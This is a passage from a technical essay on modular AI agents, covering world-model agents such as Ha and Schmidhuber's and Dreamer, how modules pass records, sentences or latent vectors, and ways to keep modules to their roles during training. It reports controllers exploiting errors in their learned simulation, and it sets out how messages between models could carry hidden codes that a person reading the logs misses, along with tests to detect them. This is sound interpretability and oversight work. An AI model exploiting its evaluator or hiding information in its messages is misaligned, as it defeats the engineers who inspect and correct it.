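M had learned from random play, and a controller searching for high scores could lead it into situations unlike any in that data, where its predictions were poor. The controller's access to M's hidden state, which had improved the driving, also made it easier for the controller to find and use these errors. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

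Their remedy was to make the simulation more random by adjusting a setting called the *temperature*, τ. If M gives the curves in its mixture the probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the simulation chooses curve i with probability

π_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j π_j^(1/τ).

Suppose M gives a 5% probability to one of two curves, the one in which a monster fires. At a temperature of 1, the monster fires 5% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to about 0.3%, and at 0.1 to about one in six trillion. At 1.15 it rises to about 7%. A higher temperature also widens each curve, so the fireballs move less predictably.

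Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controller that had looked nearly perfect in the simulation at a temperature of 0.10. At that temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. More randomness made the simulation's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the simulation too difficult to learn from. An engineer who relied on the simulated scores alone would have chosen the worst setting, so finding a good one required tests in the real game.

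*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes a related remedy, which trains the controller in many randomly altered versions of the simulation instead of just one.

### Good modules that make a bad agent

M could predict what happens in random play, but training C required accurate predictions for the situations C would learn to reach. In assume-guarantee terms, M's guarantee depended on actions resembling those in its training data, and C's training broke that assumption. Testing M on more random games would not have revealed the problem.

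V has a milder version of the same problem. It reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in Doom, which doesn't matter for dodging fireballs, but failed to reproduce some of the road tiles that matter in the driving game. V is trained to reproduce images accurately, and that training doesn't depend on which details the controller needs. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training V together with an M that also predicts rewards, but point out that V might then need retraining for each new task.

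A module can also do its nominal job poorly and still serve the agent well. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) hid most of the frames from a driving agent and gave it the output of a small network instead. They trained the network only to improve the agent's score, not to predict the hidden frames. The agent could still drive around the track with 70% of the frames missing. The network had learned to predict some upcoming turns and small movements relative to the road, but it tended to ignore the car's forward motion.

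For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) judges the error in a learned model by its effect on planning rather than by how well the model fits the data. By this standard, an engineer cannot assess the memory network on its own, because the result depends on which controller uses it.

### One name for two roles

Ha and Schmidhuber call M a memory, but its training objective is to predict. Its hidden state stores information about the past and is also used to make the prediction. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook, defines memory as "computationally accessible information about the past". Even the untrained M, which was not a useful predictor, was a memory by this definition, because the controller could use its state to find out how the car had been moving.

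The two roles often go together, because knowing the past helps to predict the future. But training a network only to predict doesn't teach it to retain information that doesn't improve its predictions. Suppose the digit agent from earlier sections had a memory network like M. After the 2 disappears, the next images are a blank and then a question mark, whichever digit came before. The network could predict both without retaining the 2, and the agent would then have no record of which digit to write. An engineer who saw only the low prediction error might conclude that the network had remembered the digit.

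### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture that gives storage and prediction to different modules. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lists six:

- The *perception* module estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* fills in what perception missed and predicts what would follow from possible actions.
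- The *short-term memory* stores past, current and predicted states, along with their costs. The world model can retrieve these records and update them.
- The *cost* module measures how bad a state is for the agent. One part of it is fixed, and a trainable part, the critic, predicts future costs.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

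To choose an action, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) points out that the agent can therefore estimate the cost of an action without trying it in the real world. All the modules are *differentiable*, which means the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. The actor uses this to improve the sequence, carries out the first action, and plans again.

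LeCun also wants the world model to predict abstract descriptions instead of every pixel. A driving agent could then ignore the leaves on the trees, much as V should have ignored the bricks. But an actor that searches for the lowest predicted cost could exploit errors in the world model, just as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did. LeCun's world model would represent several possible futures, which might help, though his paper is a proposal with no experiments to test this.

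The fixed part of the cost module is the most reassuring for someone who wants to know what each module does, because training can't change it. The configurator causes more difficulty because it adjusts the parameters of the perception module and the world model, so a test of either one applies only to the configuration the engineer tested.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) acknowledges that much was still undecided, including how to train the critic and configurator and exactly how to use the short-term memory.

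### The Dreamer agents

The Dreamer agents kept Ha and Schmidhuber's idea of training a controller inside a learned simulation, but combined some of the parts. The first version, in *Dream to Control* (2019), improved the controller by calculating how changes in its actions would affect rewards several simulated steps later. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced codes made of discrete categories. DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), used the same settings for many kinds of task. DreamerV3 has a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward.

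In DreamerV3, vision and memory both belong to the world model. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) divides this model into six networks with a single collective set of parameters. Three of them do most of the work described here:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t),

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t).

The first updates the memory, the second encodes the current image x_t, and the third predicts the code without the image. The encoder receives the memory's state h_t as well as the image, so the same image can have different codes after different histories. In Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, V received only the image, so an engineer could test it one frame at a time.

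The training connects vision and memory too. Two of DreamerV3's objectives compare the encoder's distribution q with the predicted distribution p:

L_dyn = KL(sg(q) ‖ p) and L_rep = KL(q ‖ sg(p)),

where sg means that training treats the distribution in brackets as fixed. The first trains the predictor to match the encoder. The second, as *Dream to Fly* (2025) explains in its account of a drone that flies by camera, makes the codes easier to predict. Vision therefore adapts to suit the memory, while a further objective, to rebuild the image, stops it from discarding everything unpredictable. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a variant that learns without rebuilding images.

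DreamerV3 still trains its actor and critic separately from its world model, in what *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a distinct learning loop. The agent also keeps playing the real game and adds the results to its training data. If the actor starts to exploit an error in the simulation, the new data should show what really happens, and training on it can correct the world model.

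Researchers have since replaced the recurrent memory with other kinds of network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several versions that use transformers, the networks behind large language models, or structured state-space models, which are designed for long sequences. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with all three types in Dreamer-style agents. Replacing the memory is harder than it would be with separate modules, because the encoder learns together with the memory and has to adapt to the new one.

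Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), returned to training vision first. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play, without practising in the game. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

They first trained a tokenizer to compress video frames, then froze it. Next, they trained a transformer to predict the compressed frames, and continued training it to predict actions and rewards as well. Finally, they froze the transformer and trained only two small networks attached to it, one to choose actions and one to estimate future reward. Training the whole transformer in this last stage helped slightly, but it took more computation and required continued training on the earlier objectives to preserve what the transformer had already learned.

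| Agent | Vision | Memory and prediction | Choice of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018 | Trained first, then fixed | Trained second, then fixed | Trained last |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Trained together with memory | Trained together with vision | Trained separately, over the same period |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | Trained first, then fixed | Trained second, then again with actions and rewards | Begun with the transformer, then finished separately |

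Dreamer 4 can't practise in the real game, so it needs another way to keep the controller from exploiting the simulation. Its training penalises the controller for behaving too differently from a frozen copy of itself that imitates the recorded players. This should keep the controller mostly in situations that the transformer has learned to predict. The part that predicts the next frame also receives no information about the current task, so the task can affect those predictions only through the agent's actions.

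Dreamer 4 has no separate memory module. The tokenizer, which is the visual part, uses earlier frames when it compresses the current one, so its output already contains some information about the past. The transformer gets the rest from the earlier frames and actions in its input. It uses the same layers to combine this information, predict the next frame and help choose an action.

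## What the modules pass to one another

A module's name tells an engineer what to check, but in a running agent she can check it easily only if she can read what the module sends. In the digit agent, the visual module could describe a picture of a 2 in three ways:

- as a *structured record* with named fields, such as "type: digit, value: 2, confidence: 0.97"
- as a sentence, such as "The picture shows a handwritten two"
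- as a latent vector, such as 50 numbers beginning 0.31, −1.07, 0.44

The agent could draw the 2 from a record, a sentence or a vector. But if the visual module mistakes a 7 for a 2, people can see the error only in the record or the sentence. The vectors from Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network have this problem, whereas Spaun's designers can look up the vectors it uses for concepts.

### Capacity, readers and failures

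The three forms also differ in how much they can carry. The upper limit is

C = r · log₂ N bits per second,

where r is the number of messages per second and N is the number of different messages the sender could choose from. The figures below are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of a particular agent.

| Form | Example | Capacity per second | Who can read it | How it usually fails |
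|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record | One object's class and position, once a second | About 35 bits | People and ordinary programs | It has no field or category for something important, or a field contains a false value |
| Sentence | A 12-word instruction, once a second | About 120 bits | People and language models | It is vague or ambiguous, or the receiver misunderstands it |
| Latent vector | 512 sixteen-bit numbers, eight times a second | Up to 65,536 bits | The network trained to receive it | It is wrong in a way that nobody notices |

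The record names one of 38 classes (5 bits) and gives three coordinates to the nearest centimetre within a ten-metre cube (10 bits each). Each word in the sentence counts as 10 bits, on the assumption that it is chosen from about 1,000 equally likely words. The vector's capacity is 512 × 16 × 8 bits, more than 500 times that of the sentence. A trained network is unlikely to use every possible pattern of the vector's numbers, so the real amount of information is probably much lower.

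A high-capacity channel helps the receiving module because some things, such as the exact shape of a crumpled shirt, are hard to put into words. It also leaves more room for information that the designer didn't intend to send. Even when messages are readable, a person may not be able to keep up with them. Adults read roughly four words a second, so a 12-word instruction takes about three seconds to read. If a new one arrives every second, an engineer will have to read the log afterwards or look at a sample.

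### Records in a shared memory

Purely structured records work well when designers know in advance what information the modules need to exchange. *droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021) is a platform for building agents that can run on a small wheeled robot or in the game Minecraft. Its perception modules write what they detect to a memory made of database tables, and the module that chooses tasks reads from those tables. A record might list an object's type as chair, its color as red, and its location.

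When someone types "go to the chair", the agent does the following:

1. A trained parser turns the sentence into a small program that includes a search for something labelled "chair".
2. A hand-written interpreter runs the search on the memory.
3. If it finds one chair, it creates a task to move to the recorded coordinates. If it finds several, it picks the one nearest to where the person is pointing or looking, or else the one nearest to the robot.
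4. If it finds none, it asks the person for clarification.

An engineer can follow all of this on a dashboard that shows a map of the remembered objects, the pending tasks and the latest parsed commands, and can correct a label while the robot is running. The memory also makes parts easier to replace. For example, the robot can find out what a person is attending to from a laser dot or from the dashboard, without any change to the rest of the agent.

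But the format limits what the agent can detect. Pratik and colleagues tuned their object detector for 38 classes and 298 properties. If "stool" is not among the classes, the detector may label a stool as a chair or miss it, and the interpreter cannot recover what the detector left out.

A record can also be well formed but false. Each time the robot detects a chair, the software must either add a new chair to memory or match the detection to one already there. An error can create a chair that doesn't exist or merge two real ones. Many records store only the latest observation, so if someone moves the chair while the robot is elsewhere, the robot will drive to the old position.

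The sender and receiver must also interpret each field the same way. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after one program reported the thrusters' effect in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, a unit about 4.4 times smaller. This happened even though each value was a single, readable number. Labeling the field with its unit and rejecting values in the wrong unit would have prevented the error.

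The tables in droidlet's database can also store latent vectors, which are lists of numbers taken from inside a trained network. An engineer can read the chair's label and position, but she couldn't tell what a latent vector represents by reading its numbers.

### Sentences between language-model calls

Sumers and colleagues describe working memory in a language agent as a set of named variables. Before each call to the language model, the agent builds a prompt from some of these variables. It then splits the model's reply into parts, such as an action's name and details, and stores them as variables for later steps. If the agent keeps nothing else between calls, a person can read everything that one call passes to the next.

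If modules communicate in sentences, designers don't have to decide on every possible message in advance. In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) propose an agent for communicating with customers in which one module learns what each customer responds to. That module adds a summary to the start of a language model's prompt, and the language model writes the message. They expect this design to make the agent easier to interpret and upgrade, but acknowledge that designers would have to coordinate the modules and stop errors from spreading between them.

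The learning module is meant to keep several competing hypotheses about a customer. A sentence can easily lose some of them. If the module assigns a 55% probability to a customer preferring morning messages and 45% to her preferring evening ones, the summary "prefers mornings" is readable but suggests far too much confidence. A record of both probabilities would be better here.

In many agents, modules exchange messages that combine records and sentences. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that simulates how a person uses a computer. Separate processes notice parts of the screen, recall knowledge, interpret the situation, choose an action and carry it out. They exchange records with fixed fields, and language models fill in many of those fields with text. The process that chooses an action also records the source of the idea and the expected result.

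This lets researchers edit a message or a memory and follow the consequences. In one demonstration, the agent had to open a file manager from a row of unfamiliar icons. With an empty memory, it needed six attempts. When the researchers gave it nine memories, including what the icons meant and how to open the file manager, it clicked the right icon on its first attempt. Both versions had noticed the icon at the start. The record of the successful choice cited the remembered procedure and the icon's region of the screen, so the researchers could connect the edit to the click.

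In another demonstration, the researchers added a memory of the shortcut Alt+F4, and the agent closed a window with the keyboard instead of the mouse. They made six such comparisons, two of which involved edits to memory. They ran each version only once and selected the pairs during development, so the comparisons illustrate what an edit can do but not how reliably it works.

A larger experiment gave more mixed results. Chi and colleagues changed five features of the agent, one at a time, and measured how well it predicted 1,208 actions that people had taken. Removing its assessment of the previous action made the predictions worse, and so did limiting the kinds of action it could consider. Letting it see the full screen, clearing its memory at each step, and giving it only the overall objective made no detectable difference. Working memory may still be useful to the agent. In this experiment,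 the agent also received up to two earlier screenshots and the actions that followed them, so it may have obtained the same information from those.

Even with readable records, COGENT still predicted more actions exactly than a more direct agent that used the same language model with a prompt to imitate a user (59.8% compared with 53.7%). But COGENT also made more calls to the model. A second benchmark included a simpler agent that made a similar number of calls. COGENT's mix of actions was still closer to people's than that agent's was, but the order of its actions was not significantly closer.

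### Two ways to instruct a humanoid robot

Two robot designs from 2025 illustrate the choice between passing vectors and passing words. Each has a slower model that interprets the scene and a faster one that moves the robot.

*Helix*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, passes a single latent vector from a slower model to a faster one. The slower model has 7 billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second. It compresses the relevant information from camera images, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a spoken or written request into the vector. The faster model has 80 million parameters and uses the latest vector to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second, so it issues about 25 commands for every new vector.

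The company trained both networks end to end, with corrections passing back through the vector to the slower network. Training could therefore give the vector whatever code produced the best movements.

The individual numbers in such a code need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. For example, a vector might have only two numbers, 0.6 for how far to reach and 0.2 for how tightly to grip. The slower network could instead send their sum and difference, 0.8 and 0.4. The faster network would then halve the sum of these two numbers to get the reach, and halve their difference to get the grip. The robot would move in the same way, but neither number sent would stand for reach or grip. With hundreds of numbers there are many more ways to mix them, and training for better movements does not favour the readable version.

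Figure can change the cameras or the size of one network without redesigning the other, and it presents the separation as a way to work on each independently. The trained networks are less independent than their designs. A new slow network would probably use a different code, so the fast one would need retraining, or the two would need a translator between them. The fast network also depends on timing. The company trained it on slightly outdated vectors to match the delay on the real robot, and a much faster or slower replacement for the slow network would change that delay.

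*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model makes plans and sends instructions in words to a vision-language-action model, which combines them with images to produce movements. If someone asks the robot to pack for a trip to London, the reasoning model can look up the weather and then send the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into steps lasting a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket. It can also write itself notes about simple motions, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it moves.

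| | Helix | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One latent vector | Instructions in ordinary language |
| When the sender updates it | 7–9 times a second | When it decides that the robot should start another step |
| Model that sends it | 7 billion parameters | Size apparently unpublished |
| Model that receives it | 80 million parameters | Size apparently unpublished |
| Other inputs to the receiver | The same images and joint data as the sender | Camera images |

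Writing notes helped the action model make more progress on tasks with several steps. The Gemini Robotics Team suggest that it is easier to turn a complex request first into simple instructions and then into movements than to do both at once. The improvement is encouraging for people who want readable interfaces.

Only the upper levels of the system use words, though. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the previous generation's action model, which had a large network in a data centre and a smaller decoder on the robot. The large network responded in under 160 milliseconds, and the complete path from camera image to commands took about 250 milliseconds. The decoder produced several commands at once, so the robot could still receive 50 a second. An instruction such as "pick up the jacket" doesn't contain enough detail to determine all those commands, so most of the detail has to come from the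 images and from what the action model has learned.

### The 2026 successors

Both companies have kept their basic choice. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes a slow network that still sends latent vectors to the fast one. The fast network now controls the whole body and also receives signals from touch sensors and palm cameras. A third network, with 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second.

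The boundary above this third network is much easier to inspect. The fast network sends it target positions for the joints, so an engineer can compare the requested angle of a knee with the actual angle. These targets have a physical meaning even though trained networks produce and receive them. But the third network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so engineers can no longer read a program to see how it uses the targets.

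Figure released Helix 2.5 in September. *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that the company tested it in 30 homes new to the robots. Pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56%. The company kept the architecture the same in this comparison, so the gain is not evidence for or against passing vectors between modules.

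Google DeepMind released the next generation of its Gemini Robotics models in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an action model that can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, and a new reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version of the action model with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

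The new reasoning model can work with many kinds of receiver. Developers can list an action model or a navigation program as a tool, which the reasoning model calls when needed (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). In one demonstration, it directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. Helix's slow network couldn't do this without further training, because Spot's software couldn't interpret the code that the network sends.

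The reasoning model also has to time each new instruction, which it does using video. Hansen and Xu tested it by asking which fifth of a task a robot had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment when an event occurred, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A clear instruction can therefore still arrive at the wrong time, for example while the robot is still holding the jacket above the suitcase.

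### When the readable message is incomplete

An engineer who can read every instruction may still not know everything that determined the action, because the module receiving the instructions usually has other inputs. In COGENT, the process that carries out an action also receives the original screenshot so that it can find the chosen button. A program checks that the process doesn't change the type of action or the text to be typed, but the process still works out where to click.

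On the fourth attempt with an empty memory in the icon demonstration, the written description named the smiling-face icon, which was the correct icon, but the agent clicked the browser icon. Someone reading only the messages would have thought the agent had found the file manager. Chi and colleagues therefore counted what the agent clicked rather than what the text described.

The receiver can also use only part of a message. *Gemini Robotics* reports experiments with a rival action model that moved towards familiar objects correctly but had trouble with descriptions such as "blue clip". If a table has only one clip on it, such a model will appear to follow the full instruction, and the engineer will discover the problem only when there are clips of several colours.

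A message can also carry more than it states. If an instruction has five places where either of two words would do, the sender can choose among 2⁵ = 32 versions with the same apparent meaning, which is enough to carry 5 extra bits. A sender might write "grab" for sturdy objects and "take" for fragile ones, and the receiver might learn to grip accordingly. The published work on COGENT and the Gemini robots doesn't report such a code. One would be more likely to develop if engineers trained both models together and rewarded only success at the task.

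Records also have spare capacity. In the digit agent, the visual module sends a confidence value to action selection. If this is a sixteen-bit number, it can take 65,536 values, though action selection may need only ten. Training could lead the visual module to store the previous digit in the last decimal place, so that 0.972 meant "fairly sure, and the previous digit was a 2". If a message can be sent at any of 100 moments within a second, its timing can carry up to 6.6 bits more.

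### Checking what gets through

The first step is to list everything the receiver gets, including images, stored memories and its own state from earlier steps. Knowledge from training belongs on the list too. Chi and colleagues point out that a language model may recognise an icon when the agent's memory is empty. An engineer can then use several tests to find out how much the message contributes:

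- **Change the message and keep the image.** With a red and a blue cup on the table, she replaces "red" with "blue" in the instruction. If the robot still picks up the red cup, the word isn't controlling the choice.
- **Change the image and keep the message.** If she adds a person to the background and the robot takes a different cup, something other than the instruction is affecting its choice.
- **Rewrite the message.** She rounds the numbers in a record, sends messages at fixed times, or has another program paraphrase each sentence. If the agent does just as well, it probably doesn't depend on hidden details in the originals.
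- **Let a person replace the receiver.** Hansen and Xu tested their reasoning model with a human operating the robot remotely. If the operator can't do the task from the instructions and the camera images, the instructions may be leaving something out.
- **Compare the message with the action.** A log should contain both, so that a program can flag cases such as the click on the wrong icon.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 trials with the original instructions and in only 60 with paraphrases. The original wording may have contained a hidden code, or the receiver may just be bad at understanding unfamiliar phrases. To tell these apart, the engineer could look for a word that varies with something the sentence doesn't mention, such as how fragile the object is. She could then swap only that word and see whether the grip changes. A human operator's success can also mislead her, since people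 can often guess what a vague instruction means.

Some of the same tests work for latent vectors. An engineer could save the vector that Helix's slow network produces for "pick up the ketchup" and give it to the fast network after someone has asked for the cookies. If the robot reaches for the ketchup, the vector carries the choice of object. To find out what else it carries, she would have to vary other things the slow network sees, such as whether a person is nearby, while keeping the fast network's own images the same.

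She can also reduce the capacity. If the slow network had to choose one of 1,024 codes eight times a second, it could send at most 80 bits a second instead of 65,536. She could then describe each code using examples of the situations in which it appears. The robot might lose some skill because its guidance would be less detailed. She would also need to recheck the descriptions after any further training, since the two networks could start using the same code for something else.

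## Keeping each module to its role during training

Training can change what a module does as well as what its messages mean. End-to-end training is especially likely to do this, because it penalises only the final error. Suppose an agent has to check the sentence "There are two black dogs" against a picture of two black dogs, a brown dog and a black cat. It runs three modules in turn, called "find", "filter" and "count". At least four divisions of labour give the right answer:

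| Division of labour | Output of "find" | Output of "filter" | Output of "count" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the names suggest | All three dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |
| "Find" does the filtering | The two black dogs | The same two dogs | 2 |
| "Filter" does the finding | All four animals | The two black dogs | 2 |
| "Count" does everything | Arbitrary objects | Arbitrary objects | 2, worked out from the picture itself |

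The final error is zero in every row, so nothing in it favours the first. The agent can end up in the second row as follows:

1. Early in training, all the modules are poor. Training changes the parameters θ of "find" in proportion to −(∂L/∂v)(∂v/∂θ), where L is the final error and v is the module's output.
2. The factor ∂L/∂v depends on what the later modules currently do with v. If "filter" doesn't respond to colour yet, the error falls when "find" leaves out the brown dog, so training makes "find" sensitive to colour.
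3. The answers are now right and the error is close to zero. "Filter" therefore gets almost no further correction and may never learn about colour.

A module that learns faster or receives more information than its neighbours can take over their work in this way.

### Testing modules named "find" and "filter"

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often modules perform the operations they are named for. They studied neural module networks, which turn a sentence into a small program and use a trained module for each step. In their visual task, the network takes two photographs and a sentence about them and predicts whether the sentence is true. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so any failure had to come from the modules. They first trained the modules only on the final answers.

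Each module gives every detected object a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 examples, experts marked the objects each module should have selected. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. A perfect score is 1, but the best possible here was 0.89 because the object detector missed some objects.

The network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a similar network without modules (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, "find" produced meaningless probabilities for most of the objects, but "count" still gave the correct number.

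"Count" could do this because it received visual information about the objects as well as the probabilities from earlier modules. The words also carried too much information because the network represented each one in the context of its sentence, so the representation of "car" in "red car" could already include the colour. In a sentence that mentioned eating, "find" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating.

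### Learned and ideal specialisation

In photographs, it isn't always clear what the best division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by using artificial tasks made of known rules. In the simplest, the network receives two inputs and a label c that identifies the rule, and it has to calculate

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

With R rules and R modules, the ideal is for each module to learn one rule. They trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, using four designs:

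- a single network
- a modular network that learned when to use each module from all the inputs
- a modular network that learned when to use each module from the rule label alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

The network with assigned modules usually did best. When the networks had to learn the assignment, some modules handled several rules and others did very little. One of the measures for this was

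1 − R · min_m p(m),

where p(m) is module m's share of the total use. With four modules, the result is 0 if each has a quarter of the use and 1 if one module is never used. The problem got worse as the number of rules increased, which is also when good specialisation helped most. With only a few rules, the single network often did about as well as the modular ones, and sometimes better.

The networks that learned their own assignment could have represented the ideal solution, but training didn't find it. Basing the choice of module on the rule label alone helped only slightly. Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings, so careful tuning might close part of the gap. Their results still suggest that a designer who knows the right assignment should impose it.

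### When separate wiring gives separate functions

Limiting the connections between modules might keep them to their roles. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two modules of 100 neurons, each shown a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needed only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other's digit was odd.

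They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. They also reported a standard measure of how separate the wiring is:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 if every possible connection exists and 0.5 if there are none. To measure specialisation, they compared how strongly each module's activity was linked to its own digit and to the other one:

(own − other) / (own + other).

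One version of this test uses a small readout trained to identify each digit from a module's output. If the readout got a module's own digit right 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the module would score 0.5.

On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q was above 0.49. At that level, less than 1% of the possible connections between modules were present, or fewer than 100 in each direction. At a Q of 0.35, which would normally count as quite modular, there could be almost no specialisation. This is probably because even a few dozen connections can carry far more than the one bit the task requires.

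Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with modules of 25 neurons. They also found that modules specialised more when they had separate inputs, fewer neurons and a narrow bottleneck before the output. Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one then revealed a lot about the other. This could be a problem for an agent with a camera, since successive images are usually very similar, so the current one already contains much of what a memory module is supposed to store.

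### Specialisation without assigned modules

Large language models develop some specialisation without being divided into named parts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activity with that from a different version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5% on tasks of a different kind.

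End-to-end training can therefore produce a fairly clear division of labour. But the neurons for different kinds of task were mixed together in the same layers, and the researchers had to search for them. If a designer had labelled four parts of the model beforehand, one for each ability, nothing would have made each ability develop in the part labelled for it.

### Training parts separately and freezing them

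The strongest remedy is to train a module on its own objective and then freeze its parameters, so that the final error cannot change it. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with the vision and memory networks of their driving agent.

Freezing a module doesn't stop other modules from duplicating its work. If Subramanian and colleagues had trained "find" perfectly and frozen it, the flexible "count" module could still have computed its answer directly from the picture, without using the output of "find". The designer also has to cut off information that would let other modules bypass the frozen one.

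A frozen module can't adapt to the needs of the rest of the agent. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network reproduced irrelevant bricks but failed to reproduce some road tiles. The harm can be small if the module's original training was broad enough. In Dreamer 4, training the whole transformer in the last stage instead of freezing it improved the agent only slightly.

### Supervising the intermediate outputs

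If a module has to keep learning with the rest of the agent, the designer can penalise its own mistakes as well as the final error:

L = L_final + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …,

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the errors in the modules' outputs, and each λ sets how much an error counts. If λ is very small, training may still accept a wrong intermediate output that improves the final answer.

In a version of this, Subramanian and colleagues supervised "find" and "filter" only during an earlier stage of training, using a different collection of images in which people had already labelled the objects. They also tried restricting the modules in two ways. They replaced the flexible counter with a simpler one that had no access to the objects' visual features, and they represented the word a module was working on without using the rest of the sentence.

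| Version | Sentences judged correctly | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping objects | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words represented separately | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same counter, with supervised pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same counter, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

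The best combination raised the module score to more than four times its original value but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The average score was still far below the maximum of 0.89, and scores varied widely between objects. The "find" module scored 0.71 for dogs, which were common in the data, but only 0.05 for safety pins. A module may thus perform its role well for common objects and hardly at all for rare ones.

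In a second task, the network answered questions about written passages. The researchers supervised the modules that pick out numbers and dates while training the whole network. The error in the modules' outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The general "find" module also improved, although it was not supervised directly.

More faithful modules sometimes helped the network generalise to new kinds of question. After training on questions about maximums and "greater than", the network scored 78.3 on questions about minimums and "less than" with supervised modules, and 32.3 without them. This benefit did not appear in the photograph task, where the network with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best.

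The main difficulty with this remedy is obtaining the labels. The designer also needs a suitable module for each step. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules for sorting and comparing, "find" had to do some of that work and became less faithful. Adding a general-purpose module that could answer directly from the passage improved the answers but made the other modules less faithful, because the network could bypass them.

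### Routing the training signal

A designer may know which module should learn from an example without knowing what the module's output should be. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use this knowledge to control which parameters each example changes. If a part of the network has output a, they replace it during training with

m·a + (1 − m)·sg(a),

where sg again means that training treats the value as fixed. The result always equals a, so the network calculates the same answer as before. If m is 1, the correction passes back through this part as usual. If m is 0, it stops there.

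They first tried this on a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on the half for digits 5 to 9. It could rebuild those digits but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The split was not automatic, since a network trained on only one group of digits could also rebuild the other group quite well.

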